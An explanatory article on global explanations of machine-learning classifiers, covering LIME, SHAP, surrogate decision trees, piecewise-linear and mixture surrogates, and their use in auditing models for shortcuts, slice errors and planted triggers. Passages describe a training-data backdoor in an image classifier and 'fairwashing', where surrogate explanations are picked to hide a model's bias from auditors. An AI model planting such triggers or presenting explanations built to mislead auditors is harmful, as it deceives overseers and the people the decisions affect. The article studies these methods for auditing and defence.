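# Global explanations of machine-learning classifiers and their use in finding weaknesses

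## Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

A global explanation of a machine-learning classifier describes how the classifier behaves over a whole class or population of inputs. A local explanation accounts for its output on a single input. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that aims to make trained models understandable to people, and researchers use both to look for faults that are not visible in an accuracy figure.

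Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write a supervised model as a function $h(\mathbf{x}) = y$ that maps a vector of features to a target. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, and a digit classifier turns that list into ten scores, one for each digit. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until the highest score usually falls on the correct label. A neural network can have millions of these weights, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one by one. The target model is the trained classifier that someone wants to explain.

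A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the target model labelled one photograph "wolf". A global explanation describes what generally raises the model's score for "wolf". *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) defines global methods as those that describe a model's expected behaviour over the whole data distribution. Collecting many local explanations doesn't produce a global one, and the way local explanations are produced helps explain why.

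### LIME and SHAP

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which requires only sending inputs to the target model and reading its outputs. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

For a photograph, LIME works as follows.

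1. An algorithm cuts the photograph into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A string of ones and zeros can now describe any altered copy, with 1 for a patch left alone and 0 for a patch painted grey.
2. LIME makes many altered copies. For each, it picks at random how many patches to keep and which ones.
3. It sends every copy $z$ to the target model and records the score $f(z)$ for the class in question.
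4. It weights each copy by its nearness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
5. It fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded scores by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros for $z$. To keep the result readable, a selection procedure (the lasso) first chooses $K$ patches, and least squares then sets their coefficients.
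6. The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive one marks a patch whose presence pushed the score up.

The linear model $g$ is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce the target model's outputs rather than the true labels. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, Google's Inception network gave a picture containing an acoustic guitar the scores 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME's explanation for "electric guitar", limited to 10 patches of the image ($K = 10$), included the fretboard, which makes the mistake seem fairly reasonable. They also tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that the important words were known in advance, and it recovered over 90% of those words. This is decent evidence of local faithfulness, though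 it comes from models that were already easy to interpret.

The choice of patches limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of present and absent patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Knab and colleagues add that explanations can change noticeably between repeated runs on the same input, because LIME generates the altered copies randomly.

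SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides one output among the input's features. It starts from a base value, the target model's average output, then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. The order matters for a non-linear model, so SHAP averages over all orders. The features' shares and the base value add up exactly to the output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division has this property and two other natural ones, and that LIME's regression recovers this division with a particular choice of weights. Even for a single prediction, SHAP depends on the whole dataset, because in practice it replaces unrevealed features with values drawn from it. *VARSHAP* (2025) argues that the result may therefore reflect average effects and mislead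 about a subgroup that differs from the average.

### Why local answers do not simply add up

Suppose a target model has two inputs, each either +1 or −1, and outputs $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The four possible combinations of inputs are equally common. If we define the sensitivity to $x_1$ as half the change in output when $x_1$ goes from −1 to +1 and $x_2$ stays fixed, the sensitivity is $x_2$.

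| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Sensitivity to $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1/2 |

Each row is correct as a local explanation. But the average of the sensitivity column is 0, which suggests that $x_1$ is irrelevant, even though flipping $x_1$ always flips the output. The column's average absolute value is 1, which shows that $x_1$ matters a great deal but not in which direction. The SHAP column has the same problem, with an average of 0 and an average absolute value of 1/2. Neither summary recovers the rule that the output is positive when the inputs agree.

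Applying LIME to the same model shows the source of the problem. To explain the input (+1, +1), we "remove" an input by setting it to −1, and give a sample weight $w$ if one input has flipped and $w^2$ if both have. (LIME's exponential formula has this form, with $w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$.) The least-squares slope on each input is then $(1-w)/(1+w)$. In a very narrow neighbourhood, $w$ is near 0 and the slope is near 1. The slope shrinks as the neighbourhood widens, and is exactly 0 at $w = 1$, where all four input combinations have equal weight and the local surrogate has become global. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, cite a similar theoretical result, that the LIME coefficient of an important variable can vanish when a parameter of the method changes.

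Averaging a feature's effect over many inputs can hide strong effects on individual inputs, and this is not limited to toy models. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which a feature $X_2$ had a slope of −6 when another feature was negative and +6 otherwise, then trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on 1,000 observations. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one feature varies, was almost flat for $X_2$, although the curves for individual inputs rose or fell steeply. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this problem "aggregation bias" and attributes it to interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another's value.

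People who build summaries therefore have to choose a rule for combining local values. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both the absolute value of the average and the average of the absolute values, and recommends the first for playing down features whose role changes sign. For $x_1x_2$, the first rule would discard both inputs. According to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), global SHAP summaries commonly average the absolute values, which ranks features by size. In a test on 100 sentences, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that local SHAP values carried information about the direction of a feature's effect that averaging destroyed. The local values also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

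### What a global explanation has to fix

A local explanation covers a given input and the model's output for it. The writer of a global explanation must choose which population of inputs to cover, how much detail to include and how to measure fidelity to the model. Different choices can produce different descriptions of the same model.

The population matters even for $x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ is +1 on 90% of inputs instead of half, the average sensitivity to $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.8. For an image classifier, the population might be the test photographs, the photographs that users will send next year, or synthetic images with arbitrary pixel values. Molnar and colleagues warn that when features depend on one another, changing one independently of the others produces unrealistic inputs, in regions where the model has had little or no training data. This warning applies strongly to images, because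 neighbouring pixels depend heavily on one another. They also allow that unrealistic inputs can be the right choice for studying how a model behaves outside its data. A search for weaknesses sometimes needs to study this, because attackers aren't limited to natural photographs.

A single linear model of $x_1x_2$ has slopes of zero, so it doesn't show how the output depends on the inputs. Two linear models describe the function perfectly, since the output is $x_1$ when $x_2 = +1$ and $-x_1$ when $x_2 = -1$. Four separate statements would also be perfect, but they would only repeat the table. Amoukou and Brunel aim for this middle ground by grouping inputs for which the same features matter and computing one set of importance scores per group. The Bayesian mixture model in *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) is also a compromise between one linear model and one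 explanation per image. Ribeiro and colleagues' global extension, submodular pick, instead shows the user a small selection of local explanations. For a real classifier, nobody knows beforehand how many pieces an adequate description needs.

A claim about fidelity needs to specify the inputs and the error measure. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME's surrogate for $x_1x_2$ at (+1, +1) approaches $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. This matches the target model on three of the four inputs but gives −3 instead of +1 on the fourth, so its mean squared error over the population is 4. A surrogate that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1. By this measure, LIME's surrogate is worse globally, even though it is accurate near (+1, +1). It does better on exact matches, with three compared to none. Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

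An explanation's fidelity to a model is also distinct from the model's accuracy. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features unrelated to the quantity it was meant to predict. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much performance on test data falls, correctly rated every feature irrelevant, since none improved performance. SHAP showed that the model was using them anyway. The SHAP result is more useful for finding weaknesses, because a feature that a model uses without benefit is a good place to look for problems.

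### Four kinds of weakness

A weakness here means a regular, describable way in which the target model goes wrong or can be made to go wrong. A single mislabelled photograph is an error, but it may not be an instance of a weakness. A local explanation of the error won't settle whether it is, partly because the explanation may be wrong about its own input. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. Even with independent features and exact computation, SHAP generally gives features 3 and 4 a share of a prediction that used only 1 and 2. These shares can be defended as measuring departure from a population average, in which features 3 and 4 do play a part, but someone using them to find the cause of an error would still look in the wrong place. The larger obstacle is that a claim about any kind of weakness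 covers many inputs, while a local explanation covers only one.

A classifier may depend on a few input positions, so that a small set of pixels largely controls the score for a class, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Guo and colleagues claim this happens in classifiers for digits and clothing. LIME can show which patches mattered in one picture of a shoe, but not whether the same positions matter in another picture, or whether filling them in would make the classifier label a picture of noise "shoe".

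A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. One shortcut it used was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them in the atheism group.

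They also deliberately trained a small classifier to use a shortcut, giving it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight correct and two wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations for the same ten pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations had a real effect, but the students had ten of them to compare, and 12 students had suspected snow before seeing any. The evidence that the classifier relied on snow came from the 60 other photographs. An explanation that highlights snow behind one husky is a reason to run that kind of test.

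Explaining one error doesn't show whether a classifier has a high error rate on a slice, which is a group of inputs that share a property, such as photographs of cats taken at night. Suppose a classifier mislabels one such photograph and LIME highlights the dark background. The classifier might still label nearly every other photograph in the slice correctly. Measuring the error rate requires checking its predictions on many photographs from the slice.

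An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a trigger by adding a small pattern, such as a yellow square in the corner, to some of the images and changing their labels to one he chooses. The resulting classifier can perform normally on clean images and still give the chosen label when the square appears. The images it ordinarily misclassifies don't contain the square, so even faithful explanations of those mistakes reveal nothing about the trigger. If an investigator finds an image with the square, a local explanation may well highlight the square, but the investigator then has to paste it onto other images to see whether their predicted labels change too.

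## Fitting a single simple model to a classifier

The most direct way to describe a classifier over many inputs is to train a readable model to imitate it and then study that model. LIME does this for inputs near one photograph, while a global surrogate does it for a whole population of inputs, in four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the training data, newly collected data or synthetic data.
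2. Run the target model on every input and record its output.
3. Fit a readable model to these pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity on inputs that step 3 didn't use.

People still use the procedure in this plain form. In one example, *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, trains a neural network, collects its predicted labels for the training inputs and fits a decision tree of depth 3 to those labels. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, each usually comparing one feature with a threshold, and every path ends in a leaf that holds a label. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and a reader answers at most three questions to reach one.

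Step 2 can use either the classifier's predicted label or its fuller output, the scores for every class. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture that a network scores 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". The label "dog" alone leaves out most of this information. They fitted trees to the raw class scores from which the network computes its probabilities, and these trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth.

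### Fidelity and the target model's errors

Suppose a target model errs on 50 of 1,000 test images, and a surrogate gives the same label as the target on 900 of them. The surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but the number of the target's errors it reproduces depends on which 100 images the two models disagree on.

| Where the 100 disagreements fall | Errors reproduced | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
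| All on images the target model gets right | 50 of 50 | 85% |
| In proportion: 5 on errors, 95 elsewhere | 45 of 50 | 86% |
| 50 on errors, 50 elsewhere | 0 of 50 | 95% |

(The last two rows assume that the surrogate gives the true label wherever it disagrees with one of the target model's errors.) A surrogate with 90% fidelity can therefore reproduce none of the target model's errors and still be exactly as accurate, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it shares those errors. The surrogate is certain to reproduce at least one error only if its fidelity exceeds the target model's accuracy, here 95%. It needs 97.5% fidelity to be certain of reproducing at least half of them.

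The bottom row is an extreme case, but real surrogates may well tend towards it. Target models tend to err on ambiguous images near the border between two classes, and a coarser model's border is likely to be in a different place. Anyone looking for weaknesses should measure fidelity on the known errors separately.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also found that some surrogates for networks that predict quantities had high fidelity but failed to capture what made the network better than simpler models. Several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The behaviour a surrogate misses can therefore be important even when it lowers the fidelity score only slightly.

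### Trees grown by querying

Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data because each question splits the inputs in two, leaving few examples for choosing the questions near the bottom. When the tree is fitted to a target model, that model can make up the shortage by labelling any number of newly generated inputs.

Craven and Shavlik used this in TREPAN (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, 1996). When too few training inputs reach a node, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that would also reach it and labels them with the network. The question at a node can take the form "do at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold?" TREPAN expands nodes in order of expected gain in fidelity, largest first.

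Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed the sampling further. Their algorithm fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs, and this mixture $\mathcal{P}$ serves as the population. At each leaf, the algorithm draws $n$ new inputs from the part of $\mathcal{P}$ that satisfies the conditions $C$ on the path, labels them with the target model $f$, and looks for the question that most reduces the impurity

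$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C].$$

A leaf's impurity is the chance that two inputs drawn from its region get different labels, multiplied by the share of the population in that region. The gain from a question is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of its two children, and the algorithm always splits the leaf with the highest gain. The algorithm models the population as a mixture of Gaussians, each of which treats the features as independent, so it can sample directly inside any region. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole population and discards inputs outside the region, so it gets few examples deep in the tree.

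This greedy search can fail when features interact. For $f = x_1x_2$ with four equally common inputs, the impurity at the root is 1/2. Asking about either feature leaves both halves evenly mixed, so the gain is 0 and the algorithm stops with a single leaf and 50% fidelity. A tree with two levels of questions would reach 100%. (With a finite sample, one question usually has a small gain by chance, and the next level then separates the labels.) Exact solvers avoid the problem by searching for the best tree of a given size. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they also work for surrogates when the target model's outputs replace the true labels.

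Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those grown by CART, a standard algorithm, on twelve further combinations of dataset and target model. Their trees had higher fidelity in all twelve, though sometimes by a small margin. Measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, their trees' fidelity to a random forest was 0.957 against CART's 0.945 on breast-cancer data and 0.900 against 0.818 on prostate-cancer data.

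Their main example shows how a single surrogate can help someone find faults. The target model was a random forest that sorted patients into high and low risk of diabetes using 384 features, mostly diagnoses and medications. One branch of the extracted tree covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol, and classified them as low risk if they also had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with them had seen a doctor recently, who may have recommended steps to lower their risk, while the remaining patients hadn't and may not have known they were at risk.

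The researchers then confirmed the pattern in the data and the forest. They found that, in this age and cholesterol group, patients with no previous visit had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that used the forest to allocate preventive care would withhold it from some people who needed it. None of the features in this branch was among the forest's top 40 by a standard global importance score, because the effect exists only in the subgroup. This is good evidence that a surrogate can point to a real weakness, largely because the researchers checked the pattern against the forest and the data.

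### Different surrogates for the same model

Two trees fit $x_1x_2$ perfectly. One tests $x_1$ first and the other tests $x_2$ first, and nothing in the target model makes either a better choice. Real target models allow much more variation. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest, an average pair had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 20,000 inputs per node increased this to 67%. For born-again trees, the figures were only 22% and 25%.

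Part of this instability is sampling noise. Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, their trees converge on the tree the greedy rule would produce with unlimited data, provided that no two questions tie for best. But the theorem assumes a fixed algorithm and population. Someone who fits a rule list, or samples from a different population, can get a different but equally faithful description. A sensible response is to treat a surrogate's structure as a source of hypotheses, prefer hypotheses that recur across repeated extractions, and test them on the target model.

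The choice of population affects the surrogate's fidelity. Chowdhury (2021), in *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on ten small datasets, six real and four artificial, and grew surrogate trees from three kinds of synthetic input: a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training data, points spread uniformly over the features' ranges, and an equal blend of the two. Fidelity was highest when the test inputs came from the same distribution as the surrogate's training inputs. Trees grown on the Gaussian mixture often did poorly on the uniform points, and trees grown on uniform points could lose fidelity on the original data. Trees grown on the blend did well on both for many, but not all, of the datasets. So a surrogate trained on natural inputs isn't reliable evidence of how the classifier treats unnatural ones, and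 an investigator worried about attackers has to include attack-like inputs in step 1.

### Rule sets, and how to hide a bias

In the diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on both a tree and a rule list, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients on a certain medication. On that question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree.

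The rules in a rule set have no order. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues introduced BETA, which builds rules at two levels, in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017). An outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as patients over 50, and inner rules give the target model's label within it. The algorithm selects rules from a pool of candidates, balancing how closely they match the target model against how much they overlap, how many there are and how long they are. Their later method, MUSE (2019), also lets the user pick which features define the subgroups, so a doctor who wants to know how a model treats smokers can ask for a description organised by smoking. But the search takes a lot of computation. Bastani and colleagues tried an earlier rule-set learner from the same line of work, and it didn't scale to the 384 features of the diabetes data.

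The freedom to choose among surrogates can also be used to hide a model's faults. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues took the role of a company that must explain its discriminatory model to an auditor. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that score well on both fidelity and a measure of fairness. On real data about income and reoffending, it found lists that closely matched the target model's outputs but were considerably less biased than the model itself.

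A surrogate can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women gives both groups an approval rate of 50%. It differs from the model on 100 of 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 90%. Checking fidelity separately for men and women wouldn't expose the gap, since it is 90% in both groups. An auditor who can query the target model would find the gap at once by comparing the model's approval rates for men and women.

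In a 2021 follow-up, Aïvodji and colleagues found that such explanations also held up on people outside the group used to build them, and could carry over to other target models. An analyst can also hide the bias by accident, because an ordinary fidelity score does not favour a surrogate that preserves it.

### Linear models in the leaves

An ordinary tree gives every input in a leaf the same answer, so it needs many leaves to follow a gradual change. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024), a method designed for tables of continuous features, puts a linear model in each leaf instead. The user supplies a range for every feature, which makes the population a box.

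1. It spreads $N$ points evenly through the box, using a Sobol sequence, which fills space with few gaps, and records the target model's output $y_i$ at each point.
2. It fits a linear model by least squares to the points in the current cell, which at first is the whole box. It stops there if the linear model accounts for more than 95% of the variation in the outputs ($R^2 > 0.95$), or if the cell has too few points to divide.
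3. Otherwise, it takes each feature in turn, sorts the points by that feature and gives each point a score vector $s_i = (y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,\tilde{x}_i/\sigma^2$. Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the linear model's output, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the point's features with a 1 in front, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error.
4. It adds up the scores in sorted order, $B(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i \le nt} s_i$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. If one linear model suits the whole cell, this running total stays small. If the slopes change at some value of the feature, the total drifts away from zero and turns back at that value.
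5. It cuts the cell at the feature and value where the absolute entries of $B$ have the largest sum, then returns to step 2 for both halves.

For example, a target model might output $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and $-x_1$ when it is negative, with both features between −1 and 1. The best single linear model is zero everywhere, so each error equals the target model's output. When the points are sorted by $x_2$, each point with negative $x_2$ adds $-x_1^2$ to the running sum's entry for the slope on $x_1$. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1/3 and half of the $n$ points have negative $x_2$, so this entry reaches $-n/6$ at $x_2 = 0$. When the points are sorted by $x_1$, no entry gets further than $n/8$ from zero. (Both figures leave out the factor $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt{n})$, which is the same for the two features.) GLEAMS therefore cuts at $x_2 = 0$, where the sum is furthest from zero. The target model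 is linear on each side of the cut, so the surrogate matches it everywhere.

GLEAMS also reports a global importance for each feature, which is the feature's average absolute slope over all cells, weighted by cell volume. In this example, $x_1$ has importance 1 and $x_2$ has importance 0, even though the sign of $x_2$ decides whether the output rises or falls with $x_1$. The effect of $x_2$ is entirely in the position of the cut, so a reader who looks only at the importance scores will miss it.

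Visani and colleagues tested GLEAMS on wine, house-price and Parkinson's disease data. One measure was the rank correlation between a feature's importance in a cell and how much the output actually depends on that feature there. For neural networks, GLEAMS scored 0.77 on wine, −0.19 on house prices and 0.01 on Parkinson's, while SHAP scored 0.53, 0.82 and 0.55. Visani and colleagues attribute the two low GLEAMS scores to the larger number of features in those datasets, and expect more points to help.

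Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, replaced greedy cutting with dynamic programming, which builds the best division of the data from the best divisions of smaller parts. They proved that, under stated assumptions, the result approaches the best possible fidelity for a given number of pieces. But their regions depend partly on the target model's output, so one has to run the target model on a new input to know which linear model applies to it.

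### Rudin's objection, and trees in place of networks

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that explaining a classifier with a simpler model is a mistake when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the target model perfectly would make the target model unnecessary. An imperfect explanation is wrong on some inputs, and a user can't tell which. It may also rely on different features from the target model. She advises using a readable model from the start, because such models are often about as accurate on tables of meaningful features.

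Perfect fidelity is possible in some cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to compile any random forest into the smallest tree that gives identical outputs on every input. But even that tree may be too large to read, and checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Where the compiled tree is small, Rudin's conclusion still holds, because one could deploy the tree instead of the forest.

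A more practical reply is that the person looking for faults often has no say in which model is deployed. An outside auditor may have only an interface that returns predictions. For decisions about loans or bail, I think model builders should follow Rudin's advice by default, but it does little to help an auditor examine a model that already exists.

Images are harder for her argument, because readable models of raw pixels are noticeably less accurate than networks. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, measured the gap on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In their soft decision tree, each inner node $i$ holds a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$ with one weight per pixel, and sends an image $\mathbf{x}$ to the right with probability

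$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $b_i$ is an offset and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree's output is the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together, with a penalty that discourages a node from sending nearly everything the same way.

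Frosst and Hinton trained a tree of depth 8 on the true labels, and it reached at most 94.45% accuracy on test digits, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. When they trained the tree on a combination of the true labels and the network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, about halfway between the two. They reported accuracy rather than fidelity because they meant the tree to replace the network.

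Their figures still limit the possible range of the tree's fidelity. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the network made 79 errors and the improved tree made 324, so the two disagreed on at least 245 images and at most 403. The tree's fidelity was between about 96.0% and 97.6%. That is below the network's accuracy, so by the earlier reasoning the tree might not have reproduced any of the network's 79 errors.

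### Surrogates in 2026

Recent work has changed who writes the surrogate more than it has changed the procedure. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, to write surrogates for models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. Astra could only send the models inputs and read their outputs. Each surrogate was a formula made of linear terms, terms that apply only above a threshold, and products of two variables.

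On later patients, Astra's surrogates explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the target models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a surrogate that an analyst had fitted. Astra's were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. The fit was poorest for neural networks, at 94.1%. Liu and Yang describe the long formulas as something to test, not something a clinician could read at a glance.

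They had also planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 target models, and Astra reported it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for those kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra also listed many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of these failed the test set in advance. Most of those failures were real effects too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't found in the model. Astra listed the problems separately from the surrogate, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find the flaws by reading the surrogate's 128 terms.

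Methods for fitting a simple model to a classifier now typically balance fidelity against length. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the task as minimising a penalty for unfaithfulness on a stated set of inputs plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for complexity, where $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity to give up for a shorter description. It also recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, which is useful for finding weaknesses because a single average fidelity score can't show where those regions are.

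### Why raw pixels defeat a single surrogate

Single surrogates suit clinical tables because each column has a fixed meaning, so "age over 50" means the same thing in every record. Pixels in a digit image lack this fixed meaning, since one near the centre may be dark in a 3 and light in a 0, and moving the digit slightly to one side can reverse both.

A small tree over pixels is therefore bound to be unfaithful. At depth 3, it uses at most 7 of the 784 pixels, and its eight leaves can predict at most eight of the ten digits. If the target model predicts each digit equally often, the tree's fidelity can't exceed 80%. Deeper trees are more faithful but quickly become unreadable, since a full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves.

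Soft trees ease the problem, because a person can view each filter as a picture. In a depth-4 tree that Frosst and Hinton display, one filter separates 3s from 8s by the ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. That filter is easy to understand, but the depth-8 tree behind the 96.76% figure has 255 filters with about 200,000 weights in all, and a single prediction passes through eight of them. The lower filters also make sense only for the images that the upper ones pass to them.

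Piecewise-linear surrogates are hard to fit well when the input has many dimensions. Points spread evenly through a 784-dimensional box look like television static when viewed as images, so GLEAMS would mostly be fitted to the classifier's outputs on static. A linear model of 784 pixels also has 785 coefficients, enough to fit almost any 785 points perfectly, so a high $R^2$ in a cell with fewer than 785 points is no evidence that the surrogate is accurate. These problems are worse for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

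One linear model per class would be easy to read because its weights form a single picture, but that picture would have to cover every way of writing a 7. If several linear models are fitted instead, each with a probability, no single picture has to cover them all, and pixel space doesn't have to be divided into boxes. For photographs, the usual alternative is to fit the surrogate to concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels.

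## Fitting a mixture of linear models to a classifier

A mixture of regressions is a set of linear models, called components, each of which has a probability and accounts for some of the data. Guo and colleagues use such a mixture, which they call DMM-MEN (Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets), as a surrogate for an image classifier. Many images share each component, so a person has only a few sets of pixel weights to read per class.

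### The mixture density

Fitting starts with images of one class, say 7s, each written as a row $\mathbf{x}_i$ of $p$ pixel values. The target model gives every image a probability $q$ of being a 7. A linear model can output any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so Guo and colleagues first convert $q$ to its logit, $\log(q/(1-q))$. The logit is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 for 0.99 and about 9.2 for 0.9999. These logits are the outputs $y_i$ that the surrogate has to reproduce, and DMM-MEN models them with the density

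$$p(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, N(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i\boldsymbol{\beta}_j,\ \sigma_j^2).$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ holds component $j$'s coefficients, one per pixel, and $\mathbf{x}_i\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ is the logit that this component predicts for image $i$. $N$ is a normal density centred on that prediction with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The weights $\pi_j$ add up to 1. Drawing $y_i$ from this mixture is equivalent to picking component $j$ with probability $\pi_j$ and then drawing $y_i$ from that component's normal density. A hidden indicator $z_i$ records which component was picked for image $i$. Estimating these indicators sorts the images into groups that share a linear model.

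### How many components

To avoid fixing the number of components in advance, Guo and colleagues start from a Dirichlet process, a prior over infinitely many components, and generate its weights by "stick-breaking". Take a stick of length 1 and break off a fraction $u_1$, whose length is $\pi_1$. Then break a fraction $u_2$ off the remainder to get $\pi_2$, and continue, so that

$$\pi_j = u_j \prod_{l=1}^{j-1}(1-u_l).$$

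With $u_1 = 0.5$, $u_2 = 0.4$ and $u_3 = 0.5$, the first three weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, and 0.15 of the stick is left. The fractions come from a Beta$(1, \alpha)$ distribution, whose mean is $1/(1+\alpha)$. A small $\alpha$ therefore puts most of the weight on a few components, and a large $\alpha$ spreads it over many. DMM-MEN puts a prior on $\alpha$, so its value depends partly on the data.

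A program can't store infinitely many components, so Guo and colleagues stop at $J$ and give the last component the rest of the stick. With $J = 10$, this remainder averages $(\alpha/(1+\alpha))^9$, which is 0.2% of the stick for $\alpha = 1$ but 13% for $\alpha = 4$. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper didn't see the need for a limit, since their sampling method can determine the number of components without one. The limit does no harm if $J$ is large enough for some components to stay empty, but Guo and colleagues don't give $J$ in the main text.

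### Why correlated pixels call for an elastic net

Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke tend to be light or dark together, and many pixels near the edge are black in every image. MNIST also has only about 6,000 training images of each digit, so if eight components shared them equally, each would have 750 images from which to estimate 784 coefficients. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2017) say that a conventional Bayesian mixture of regressions can't approximate a deep network on pixels like these.

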